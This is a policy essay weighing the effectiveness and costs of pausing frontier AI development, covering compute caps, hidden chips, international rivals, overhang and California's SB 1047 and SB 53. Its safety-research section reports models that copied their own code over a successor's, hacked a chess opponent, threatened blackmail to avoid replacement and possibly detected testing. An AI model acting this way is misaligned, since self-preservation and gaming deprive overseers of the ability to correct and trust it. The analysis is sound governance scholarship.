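To stay effective, a limit on training compute has to fall as training methods improve. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict enough limit might also slow that improvement. How strict it would have to be depends on how much compute a typical discovery takes.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) made the first systematic estimate of how much compute it takes to develop new algorithms. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence. He started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 because both developers had published detailed accounts of their training. He listed 36 pretraining techniques used in these models and their predecessors. For each technique, he added up the compute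 for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

Many of the 36 techniques took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design on which nearly all language models build, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could repeat them in about three and a half hours. Nine of the techniques took almost no compute. Techniques like these often do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model, although some checks need many chips for a short time.

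Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under a cap on the operations a developer may use in a given period, or under a cap on the hardware it may own. A budget of roughly 10^21 FLOP, the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, even though it is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in American law. A limit of eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett favors limits on AI development, and the conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for that position.

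Half of the techniques may not account for half of the progress, though, because the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments, later tests on larger models and anything closed labs didn't publish, so the figures probably understate how much compute real research takes. But researchers under a compute cap would save compute by running smaller experiments and dropping weak ideas sooner.

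Researchers would find it harder to cut back on large-scale tests. AI developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). A lab with eight chips could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell which would help a frontier model. Research is also using more compute. Among techniques that took a significant amount of compute to develop, Barnett found that the total per technique rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, developing a typical technique in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research.

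Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the best reason to expect more from a cap. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. They assume that the discovery of new methods depends on the compute available for experiments, and they allow for ideas getting harder to find. From this they derive

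growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where research compute includes both experiments and training runs, and c is a constant. If research compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. If it stopped growing, progress would become slower and slower. The earlier estimate that a fixed limit on compute would stretch a year's progress to about 22 months assumed that methods kept improving at the old rate, so on this model the delay would be longer.

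There is little evidence for Whitfill and colleagues' model. Within two families of open-weight AI models, time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, but they do not consider this decisive. They also assume that compute is the only bottleneck, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips. This assumption was easier to accept in 2025, before METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI. But Kaplan pointed out that AI research still depends heavily on compute, so compute probably remains a large part of the bottleneck.

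A cap on a developer's total research compute would probably slow progress, but nobody can predict well by how much. A cap on single training runs would slow it less, because the developer could use the chips this freed up for experiments.

### Checking limits on research

A pause could also forbid some of the research. Scher, who also works at MIRI, lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check whether other countries were obeying such a rule. Many of these mechanisms have precedents in other fields. He leaves open which research the rule should cover.

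| Mechanism | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | The US securities regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 | Needs an insider who is willing to talk |
| Short-notice inspections anywhere in a member country | Chemical Weapons Convention | No country has ever used this right |
| Auditors who work full-time inside AI companies | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants since 1978 | Reaches only organizations that inspectors know about |
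| AI systems that review research code | Automated checks for bugs and security flaws | Inspectors have to confirm that all the code goes through the review, and that nobody has fooled the reviewer |
| Chips that run only approved models | Digital locks on films and software | Such locks have a poor record |

Inspectors could also review training on large monitored clusters for new methods. A hidden team might develop a method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to build a frontier model with it, and inspectors there could notice the method. This check would fail if the team had a large secret cluster, or if training became so efficient that a small cluster was enough.

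People with the skills to advance frontier AI are also scarce, and Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of them. He guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If he is roughly right, a ban could slow research a great deal even if inspectors missed some small teams.

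Interviews and informants can help expose secret projects only while people do most of the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there may be few researchers who could reveal it. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and is unsure how well countries could verify a ban. Limits on research would work best if governments combined them with a cap on total compute and introduced them before AI systems could replace the researchers.

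### Finding hidden chips as the limit falls

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks for governments: supervising known chips, bringing newly made chips under supervision, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain feasible as the limit falls, but not the third, because a smaller data center is enough to break a lower limit.

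Satellites are the main tool for that search. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that examined satellite images detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s looks much like other commercial buildings, and one with 100 uses about as much electricity as a mid-size business.

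The table combines these findings with the assumption that H100s run at 40% of their maximum speed. It gives the number of H100s that could exceed each limit in about ten months, and how easily outsiders could find a data center of that size if nobody was hiding it.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to exceed it in ten months | How easily outsiders could find them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | Easily |
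| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | In most cases |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | With difficulty |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | Hardly at all |

Existing proposals for international agreements set their strictest limits anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a limit has to fall tenfold about every 15 months to stay equally strict. On the slower estimate of algorithmic progress, it has to fall tenfold about every 27 months. A pause that began with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, where detection is fairly good, could therefore need a limit so low within two or three years that detection would be poor.

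A pause could also fail to slow progress if developers trained AI systems in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could completely rule out a hidden data center with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, not evidence that one exists. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

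Governments would do better to track chips before anyone can hide them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced AI chips, using machines from ASML and memory from three other firms. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a supervised data center, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Inspectors would then need to search only for chips bought before the agreement.

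*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and whether governments could reverse them. A country that refuses inspections can later accept them. It is difficult to recover chips that have spread to many owners or to withdraw published methods for training one model across many small sites, and almost impossible to take back better algorithms.

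Preventing the training of a dangerous model is easier than controlling its use afterward. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it once it is trained, and nobody knows how to prove to other countries that every copy has been deleted. A pause that failed to prevent the training would therefore have to control far more machines.

Barnett wants governments to start recording where chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. These steps would not stop any training, and they are also useful to a government that only wants to slow or steer AI. But nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, so a government that waits for clear evidence may wait too long.

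A pause could slow the leading companies even if small sites escaped detection, because those companies have large data centers that everyone knows about. But it would not slow a well-hidden state project, and if such a project were close to the frontier, holding everyone else back could put it in the lead.

### Careful developers and careless ones

A pause can do similar harm within one country. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause improvements in general AI capabilities, production of the most useful chips, and research on better algorithms. But he worried that a campaign for this would produce a weaker law, with enough loopholes that it could become an "honor system". People worried about the risks would then withdraw from AI development, others would race ahead, and safety work would fall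 further behind.

Loose wording can have this effect even if nobody leaves the field. Suppose a law forbids training above 10^26 FLOP but doesn't define training. The hypothetical model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining and 1.25 × 10^26 in total with RL. If a careful lab follows the spirit of the law and cancels such a model, a rival that follows only the letter can count pretraining alone, go ahead with its own and gain an advantage.

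80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that when one company voluntarily holds back, its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. The least careful company can also lead others to lower their safety standards. In a 2025 update to its safety framework, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

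In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could shift AI work from companies to the military. He expects the work would then be less open and more focused on destructive uses, with perhaps less competent safety work.

Karnofsky thought a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had not joined, and chips and algorithms kept improving. Such a law would show other countries that the US took the threat seriously, and better enforcement might follow. But he expected a pause by executive order to be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next president was likely to cancel it.

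He had little confidence in either judgment. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He was working at the time on responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to pause under certain conditions, and readers may want to take that into account. But he wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything the companies impose on themselves.

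Drafters can reduce the problem by writing the law with the developer most likely to exploit it in mind. The law can specify which operations count and set penalties larger than the profit from a violation. Auditors can examine every developer above the reporting threshold, even those with good reputations. Rivals then have to give up most of what a careful lab gives up. This approach costs more than letting companies certify themselves, and it works only where the government has power over all the serious competitors.

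Bostrom finds a surgical pause by a single leading lab relatively attractive, because it needs no new agency and ends by itself when a rival catches up. Leads are now so short that such a pause would end soon.

### Rivals abroad

The usual objection to an American pause is that China would carry on and take the lead. How soon that would happen depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American labs, though the two estimates rest on different evidence.

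The estimate of the present gap relies mostly on Epoch AI's comparison of public release dates. That estimate may be too low, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for this. The estimate of how large the gap would be if Chinese labs did not follow American ones starts from compute. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months.

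Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives roughly the gap Epoch AI observed, which is some support for the calculation. But evidence on distillation is scarce, so IFP had to rely on cases such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that following shortens the gap by somewhat more than 6.5 months, partly because training data gets cheaper for labs that wait.

If these estimates are about right, an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese labs would have weaker models to distill and fewer proven methods to copy. The AI Futures Project adds that they would have worse algorithms and models to steal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, but thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing.

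ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American labs' compute, or on their use of AI for research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. It also considers a rule that makes companies test finished models for longer before release. If companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would get new material from those models about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. But the rule would not slow progress at the frontier, because the companies would keep building better models in private.

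American labs are also trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defenses have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If such defenses last, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American pause would do less to slow it.

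On this evidence, a pause by the US alone would slow AI progress worldwide less than it slowed American labs, and could probably last about a year before China caught up. The pause would make matters worse if China then took the lead with weaker safeguards, or if fear of losing made both countries race harder. The strongest reply to this objection is that China depends on American work in the short term. A longer pause would need an agreement that includes China, and hidden chips would again be a problem.

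### What happens when the pause ends

Chips and ideas can accumulate during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean how much more capable leading labs could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

Suppose a one-year pause stops all large training runs, but chip production and small experiments continue. The leading lab's compute doubles every six months, so it has four times as much at the end of the year. Better methods have also made training three times as efficient. The first large run after the pause can then use 12 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without the pause, the lab might have made this jump in several steps and studied each model before building the next. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to adapt to the models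 in between.

Some versions of the argument use larger numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined a three-year pause in which three new generations of chips each quadrupled the compute a dollar could buy, a 64-fold increase overall. But Barnett cites a trend of only about 1.3-fold a year for training compute per dollar, or 2.2-fold over three years. Labs' compute grows mostly because they spend more, and investors may be less willing to pay for chips that a lab can't use for training.

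The post itself argues that capabilities would not quickly and fully catch up after a pause, and that a pause delays superintelligence if it would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. *Cruxes for overhang* places the outcome "somewhere in the middle" between resuming at the old rate and catching up completely, but doesn't specify where.

Some historical evidence supports partial catch-up. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks at the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engines kept improving. Significant progress did not resume until 1963, when the record rose extremely fast for two years, without quite reaching the old trend, and then stalled again. An earlier interruption produced no catch-up. OpenAI's rapid progress in pretraining in 2026 may be a closer example, if the company did apply two years of accumulated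 research at once.

Gan's model can be used to calculate how much of a delay would last. It covers the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Suppose a pause stops all work on capabilities for the first 12 months, after which the lab returns to its usual share of compute and compute grows at its usual rate.

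| The lab's compute during the pause | Months from restart to finish | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruples, as usual | 11.2 | 5.2 months |
| Doubles | 14.4 | 8.4 months |
| Stays the same | 18 | 12 months |

If chips accumulate as usual during a one-year pause, the pause delays progress by only about five months. This calculation assumes that no new ideas are developed during the pause, so the delay would be shorter if small-scale research continued.

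The same pause could also make matters worse, because the lab gets through the dangerous period in about 11 months instead of 18. Bostrom thinks safety work achieves most late in development, when researchers can study something close to the final system. If he is right, gaining a year before the dangerous period may not make up for shortening it by nearly seven months.

Limits on chips deal with this directly, as the bottom row of the table shows. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include caps on chip production. Moving existing chips to other work is less disruptive but only a partial solution. One option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers during a pause. The project acknowledges that companies might still produce training data in advance and keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

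A gradual restart could preserve the delay without limiting chip production. In Gan's scenario, a lab normally uses half of its compute for capability research. Its compute quadruples during a year-long pause, so an eighth is then enough for that research to resume at its original speed. If a regulator held the lab to that share, every later milestone would arrive 12 months late. The lab could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or do safety research.

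Gan calculates that if the lab spent the first year entirely on safety research, restarted in this way and put the spare compute into safety as well, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%, at a cost of 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

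A slow restart is also hard to maintain when several developers are competing. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord warns that a moratorium could leave many developers crowded just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. On Gan's assumptions, the first developer to return to using half its compute would advance twice as fast as those still using an eighth of theirs.

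## Costs to people and work the rule was not aimed at

A pause is meant to reduce the number of new frontier models companies produce while it lasts, so if it works, people go without whatever good those models would have done. It can also cause collateral damage by stopping work that nobody meant to stop, such as a protein model that happens to need a large training run.

Critics and advocates of a pause often classify the same loss differently. Suppose a one-year pause delays a general model that would have sped up the search for a cancer drug. An advocate who thinks the model is dangerous accepts the delay as part of stopping it, and may add that the drug will still arrive a year late. A critic who thinks the model is safe sees the delay as collateral damage, because patients who die during that year never get the drug. They may disagree only about whether the model is dangerous. Common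 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* quotes both views from the same evening in November 2026. Amodei gave AI's "great benefits" as a reason not to pause, while Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", a law whose purpose, for him, is that those systems not exist.

### Scientific and medical models

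A limit based only on FLOP applies equally to a chatbot and a protein model trained with the same amount of compute. No law has yet stopped such a protein run, so there is little direct evidence of the damage, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP would probably affect few scientific models at first. But if regulators cut the limit to a sixth of its level each year, a protein model that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train would be over it in two years. Regulators would be making these cuts because language models had become more efficient, even if the protein model was no more dangerous than before.

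A drafter could exempt models built for science or medicine, but such models can be turned to harmful uses. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of California's current law by the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the drug-design system MegaSyn proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours once researchers rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. An exemption based on a model's purpose would have covered MegaSyn until the researchers made that change.

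### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was a safety bill, not a pause, but the 2024 fight over it is the best-documented dispute about whom a compute threshold would hurt. The bill, archived in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the training compute ($10 million for a $100 million run), and up to 30% for a later violation.

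Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in the op-ed *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that the bill would hurt universities and "little tech". She granted that academic models were below the threshold, but argued that they would exceed it if universities got the funding they needed. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said that a company like Google can set up compliance systems much more easily than a startup can.

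Supporters of SB 1047 had the better argument about direct costs. Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that the duties applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million on training compute, or at least $10 million on fine-tuning a model that expensive. Officials could change the FLOP threshold but not the dollar amounts. A supporters' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, concluded that the vast majority of startups would have few or no new duties.

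The bill's indirect effects on universities and startups were harder to dismiss, because both build on models that larger companies release. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, warned that without open models there would be no AI startups or academic research on large models (The Nation, 2024). So the bill's effect on small organizations depended mostly on how it affected open-weight developers.

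Much of that argument was about the shutdown requirement. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that a developer cannot shut down a copy of its model that somebody else has downloaded, because it does not control that copy. This objection does not apply to the amended bill. Amendments had limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*.

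Liability for fine-tuned versions was a more serious problem. A person who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the compute that made the original a covered model. The California Assembly analysis compared this threshold with OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Someone could therefore use about 25 million times the compute needed to start changing the model before becoming responsible for the result, and until then the original developer could be held responsible for changes it had never seen.

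Li argued that no developer can predict every use of its model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), replied that open models can do irreversible harm, which a developer can't prevent by forbidding illegal uses in its terms of service. Both arguments start from the fact that nobody can recall an open model, which makes liability a heavy burden for its developer and makes a careless release dangerous.

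Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) said the bill missed smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large ones. Mowshowitz doubted that the first complaint was sincere, since a bill that also covered small models would have been even less likely to get a signature. Whatever Newsom's motives, a legislature can't fix both faults by moving the threshold, because lowering it to cover more small models would also cover more harmless uses.

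### What SB 53 changed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li and two others to recommend a framework. The legislature drew on their report for SB 53, which became law in 2025. The table combines the committee's analysis with the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI model above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | General-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP |
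| Release of a risky model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; large developers publish their risk assessments |
| Fine-tuning by others | Original developer can remain responsible up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties for a fine-tuner who has not used 10^26 FLOP |
| Shutdown capability | Mandatory | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Largest civil penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million |

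SB 53 avoids most of the collateral damage that critics predicted, partly because it requires much less. Brookings describes its approach as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. A pause can't take that approach because it has to freeze something. SB 53 also leaves gaps that would matter more in a pause. It doesn't cover specialized models for designing viruses, however large, and according to its own findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

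### Research on efficiency, and owners of chips

Better training methods let developers get around a compute limit by training more capable models with the same compute, so some pause proposals would also restrict research on these methods. But people with few chips rely on this research to do more with them. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, after three years a university can use the same chips to train a model that would have needed 216 times as many at the start, although small runs probably gain less than large ones. A ban on efficiency research would deny these gains to the university as well as to the frontier labs.

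Distributed training, in which many small sites train one model together, presents the same difficulty. It could let several universities pool their chips or let a cheater avoid building a conspicuous data center. A rule about methods can't separate these uses, because the method is the same in both. Such a rule would also reach into ordinary computer science departments, since about half of the techniques that Peter Barnett studied would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. It would burden those departments even if governments found a way to check compliance.

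The costs to chip owners grow as the limit falls. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity and purpose of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records for seven years. It would have applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That threshold would have exempted nearly every owner, but an exempt cluster a tenth of that size, running at 40% of its maximum speed, can carry out 10^26 operations in about ten months.

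To enforce a pause with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, regulators would have to monitor owners of as few as about 100 chips. Many would be businesses or laboratories with no plans to train a frontier model, and they might have to register their chips, admit inspectors or rent computing power instead of owning it. A drug company might not want to tell its cloud provider what it was working on. Limits on chip development would affect even more people, since graphics processors are also used in consumer electronics and scientific computing.

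### Safety research

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would harm safety research, which it is meant to help. Researchers try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would limit them to models that Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Belrose compared this to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general system to study. Belrose thought the theory and toy experiments they produced achieved very little and may have misled the field. Belrose also considered alignment and capability almost inseparable, because methods that make a model follow instructions better also make it more useful.

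The main reply is that existing models have plenty of faults left to study. The California committee's analysis lists several experiments from around 2025 that found such faults in existing models. A model due for replacement inserted its own code where its successor was supposed to go. Models losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program. Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer after being told that the engineer was having an affair and would soon replace it. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay pretraining and move engineers to safety and security also suggests that the company expected to make progress on safety without the next model.

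The same experiments partly support Belrose. A pause at GPT-4's level would have prevented Claude 4, so researchers could not have studied how it behaves when threatened with replacement. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, models built on larger base models also misbehaved less, though they may have detected that they were being tested. Belrose was probably right that researchers can learn things from stronger models that they can't learn from weaker ones, but too optimistic about how much remained to fix.

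How much safety research a pause would prevent depends on where it sets the ceiling on capability. The comparison with the years before 2020 doesn't fit a pause at the late 2026 frontier, because researchers would still have models that can hack companies and get out of test environments. They would lose much of this access if governments destroyed the strongest existing models, as one proposal suggests. Outside researchers would also lose access if the pause stopped companies from releasing open-weight models. Wherever the ceiling was set, nobody could study problems that appear only in models above it, which matters a lot if, as Bostrom thinks, safety work achieves the most late in development.

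Belrose predicted that safety researchers would have to wait for government approval. One reader of the essay replied that most proposals would not require this unless they covered fine-tuning, and suggested exempting fine-tuning runs below 10^23 FLOP. That limit would allow a model with 10^12 active parameters to be trained on about 17 billion tokens, which is enough for a great many experiments. But it is also about 80,000 times the amount that starts to change a model's behavior, so a company could use the exemption to make a model more capable.

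### Which companies gain

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, September 2026) reported that critics worried a slowdown could strengthen the frontier labs' hold on the industry just as others were trying to catch up. Opponents had said much the same about SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024).

Whether a pause protects the leading companies depends on how it sets the limit. If a regulator freezes every company at its current level, the leader keeps the better product throughout the pause and saves the cost of training its successor. If all companies face the same ceiling, customers may choose mainly on price once the followers have caught up. If the rule binds only the leader, for instance through a revenue test, a follower can overtake it.

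Compliance costs favor large companies under any of these designs. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 25% for one with $20 million. Exempting the smaller company solves this, but that company may then be the one that builds a dangerous model.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, as Kohler notes. This is some evidence against the claim that the bill would have protected them, though a company may oppose a law that costs it money even if the law costs its rivals more. People also disagree about whether concentration is harmful. Someone who mainly wants regulators to monitor every frontier developer may prefer three developers to thirty, while someone who fears that a few companies will hold too much power will see the same result as seriously damaging.

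### Five projects and two thresholds

The table shows five invented training projects. Danger is scored from 0 to 10, and the law aims to stop projects that score 6 or more. In practice a regulator would not know these scores, so it uses compute instead.

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | Danger | Limit of 10^26 | Limit of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab's general model | 4 × 10^26 | 9 | Stopped | Stopped |
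| A follower's general model, trained more efficiently | 6 × 10^25 | 8 | Missed | Stopped |
| A drug company's protein model | 2 × 10^26 | 2 | Wrongly stopped | Wrongly stopped |
| An open language model from a group of universities | 3 × 10^25 | 3 | Allowed | Wrongly stopped |
| A small model for designing viruses | 10^24 | 7 | Missed | Missed |

The high limit misses two dangerous projects and wrongly stops one harmless one. The low limit misses one dangerous project and wrongly stops two harmless ones. To stop the virus model as well, the regulator would have to set the limit below 10^24, which would stop all five projects. No single compute limit separates the dangerous projects from the harmless ones, because the protein model uses 200 times as much compute as the virus model but is much less dangerous. A limit on pretraining loss would lead to similar errors, since it could stop GPT-4.5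 before the more capable o3.

Each limit leads to three mistakes in this example, so the low limit is better only if a miss is worse than a false catch. But the example has as many dangerous projects as harmless ones between the two limits, and a real regulator would probably face many more harmless ones. If only one of 50 projects between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP were dangerous, lowering the limit would stop 49 harmless projects to catch it, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false catch.

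### Exemptions, licenses and waivers

Under the low limit, an exemption for universities would cover the open language model, and it would also give the follower a reason to move its project into a university partnership. An exemption for medicine would cover the protein model. But if regulators later lowered the limit, they could not rely on the medical label, because the developer of the virus model might claim to be designing vaccines. They could instead set a separate, lower limit for biological models, like the one in the 2023 executive order. That limit would catch the virus model, but also the protein model.

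SB 1047 had this problem repeatedly. The first three rows below come from the California Assembly analysis, and the last follows from the wording of the final bill.

| What the bill exempted | Whom or what this would spare | The gap it opened |
|---|---|---|
| "Derivative" models, including unmodified copies | People who adapt someone else's model | A developer could copy its own model to other machines and call the copy a derivative |
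| Computing clusters | Companies that rent out computing power | A lab that trained on its own cluster might claim the exemption |
| Harm from information that is already public | Models that repeat what a search would find | Another advanced AI might have put the information online |
| Copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million | Small businesses | Read literally, the bill no longer covered a copy that somebody had cheaply made more dangerous |

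The committee's amendments closed the first two gaps. They narrowed the exemption for public information, though the committee called the result imperfect.

An early version of SB 1047 tried to exempt models based on danger instead of size. A developer could avoid most of the duties by giving reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee removed the exemption. A pause that excused "safe" models would face the same difficulty.

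With licensing, an official could judge all five projects correctly, allowing the protein model and refusing the virus model. But the official would need to understand both models and would have to receive an application for the virus model. Applicants would also have to wait. A large company can support itself for six months with sales of its existing products, while a startup with one planned model may run out of money.

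A waiver lets an official lift a general ban for a particular project, as US officials could when the government paused funding for some virus research in 2014. Waivers make sense for urgent medical or safety work, but a broad definition of that work could allow the training that the pause was meant to prevent. For example, a lab might truthfully say that it needs to train a stronger model to study deception. Governments could confine such work to approved sites, which would limit who can use the model but wouldn't prevent its creation. Waivers can reduce the harm a pause does to small developers, but applicants with good lawyers and political connections would probably get more of them, so they could end up favoring large developers.

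### Whether these costs are small by comparison

Advocates can accept all these costs and reply that they are tiny beside the catastrophe a pause is meant to prevent. The comparison can be written as

net benefit = (reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm from a catastrophe) − cost of the pause

If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the pause, then the pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. For someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, the ratio is far higher, so almost any reduction in risk justifies the pause.

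This reply depends on the pause reducing the risk of catastrophe. If a pause moves development to less careful companies or causes a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, it increases the risk, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the weaker the case for the pause. Belrose thinks a pause would probably increase the risk, so pointing out how bad a catastrophe would be doesn't answer the argument.

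Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how likely a catastrophe is without one. Representative Zoe Lofgren, an opponent of SB 1047, complained that it addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks", as Kohler reports. That complaint was stronger in 2024 than after OpenAI's agents hacked companies in 2026, though those attacks fell far short of a catastrophe.

Even if advocates are right about the danger, their reply justifies only restrictions that help reduce it. Stopping the drug company's protein model makes nobody safer if officials can reliably tell it from a weapons project. If they can't, and dangerous projects would use a medical exemption as cover, stopping the protein model may be necessary to stop them.

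## Three detailed designs: a compute treaty, inference-only chips and a waiting period

Most calls for a pause are too vague for anyone to tell what they would stop. Three proposals are detailed enough to examine: a draft treaty that limits training compute, a plan to replace today's AI chips with chips that can run models but not train them, and a rule that makes developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The questions for each are what officials would measure, whom the rule would bind, what it would fail to stop, who else it would burden and how long it could last.

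### A treaty that limits training compute

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, so they want to stop anyone from building it until that changes, which might take decades. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the treaty limits compute.

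| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

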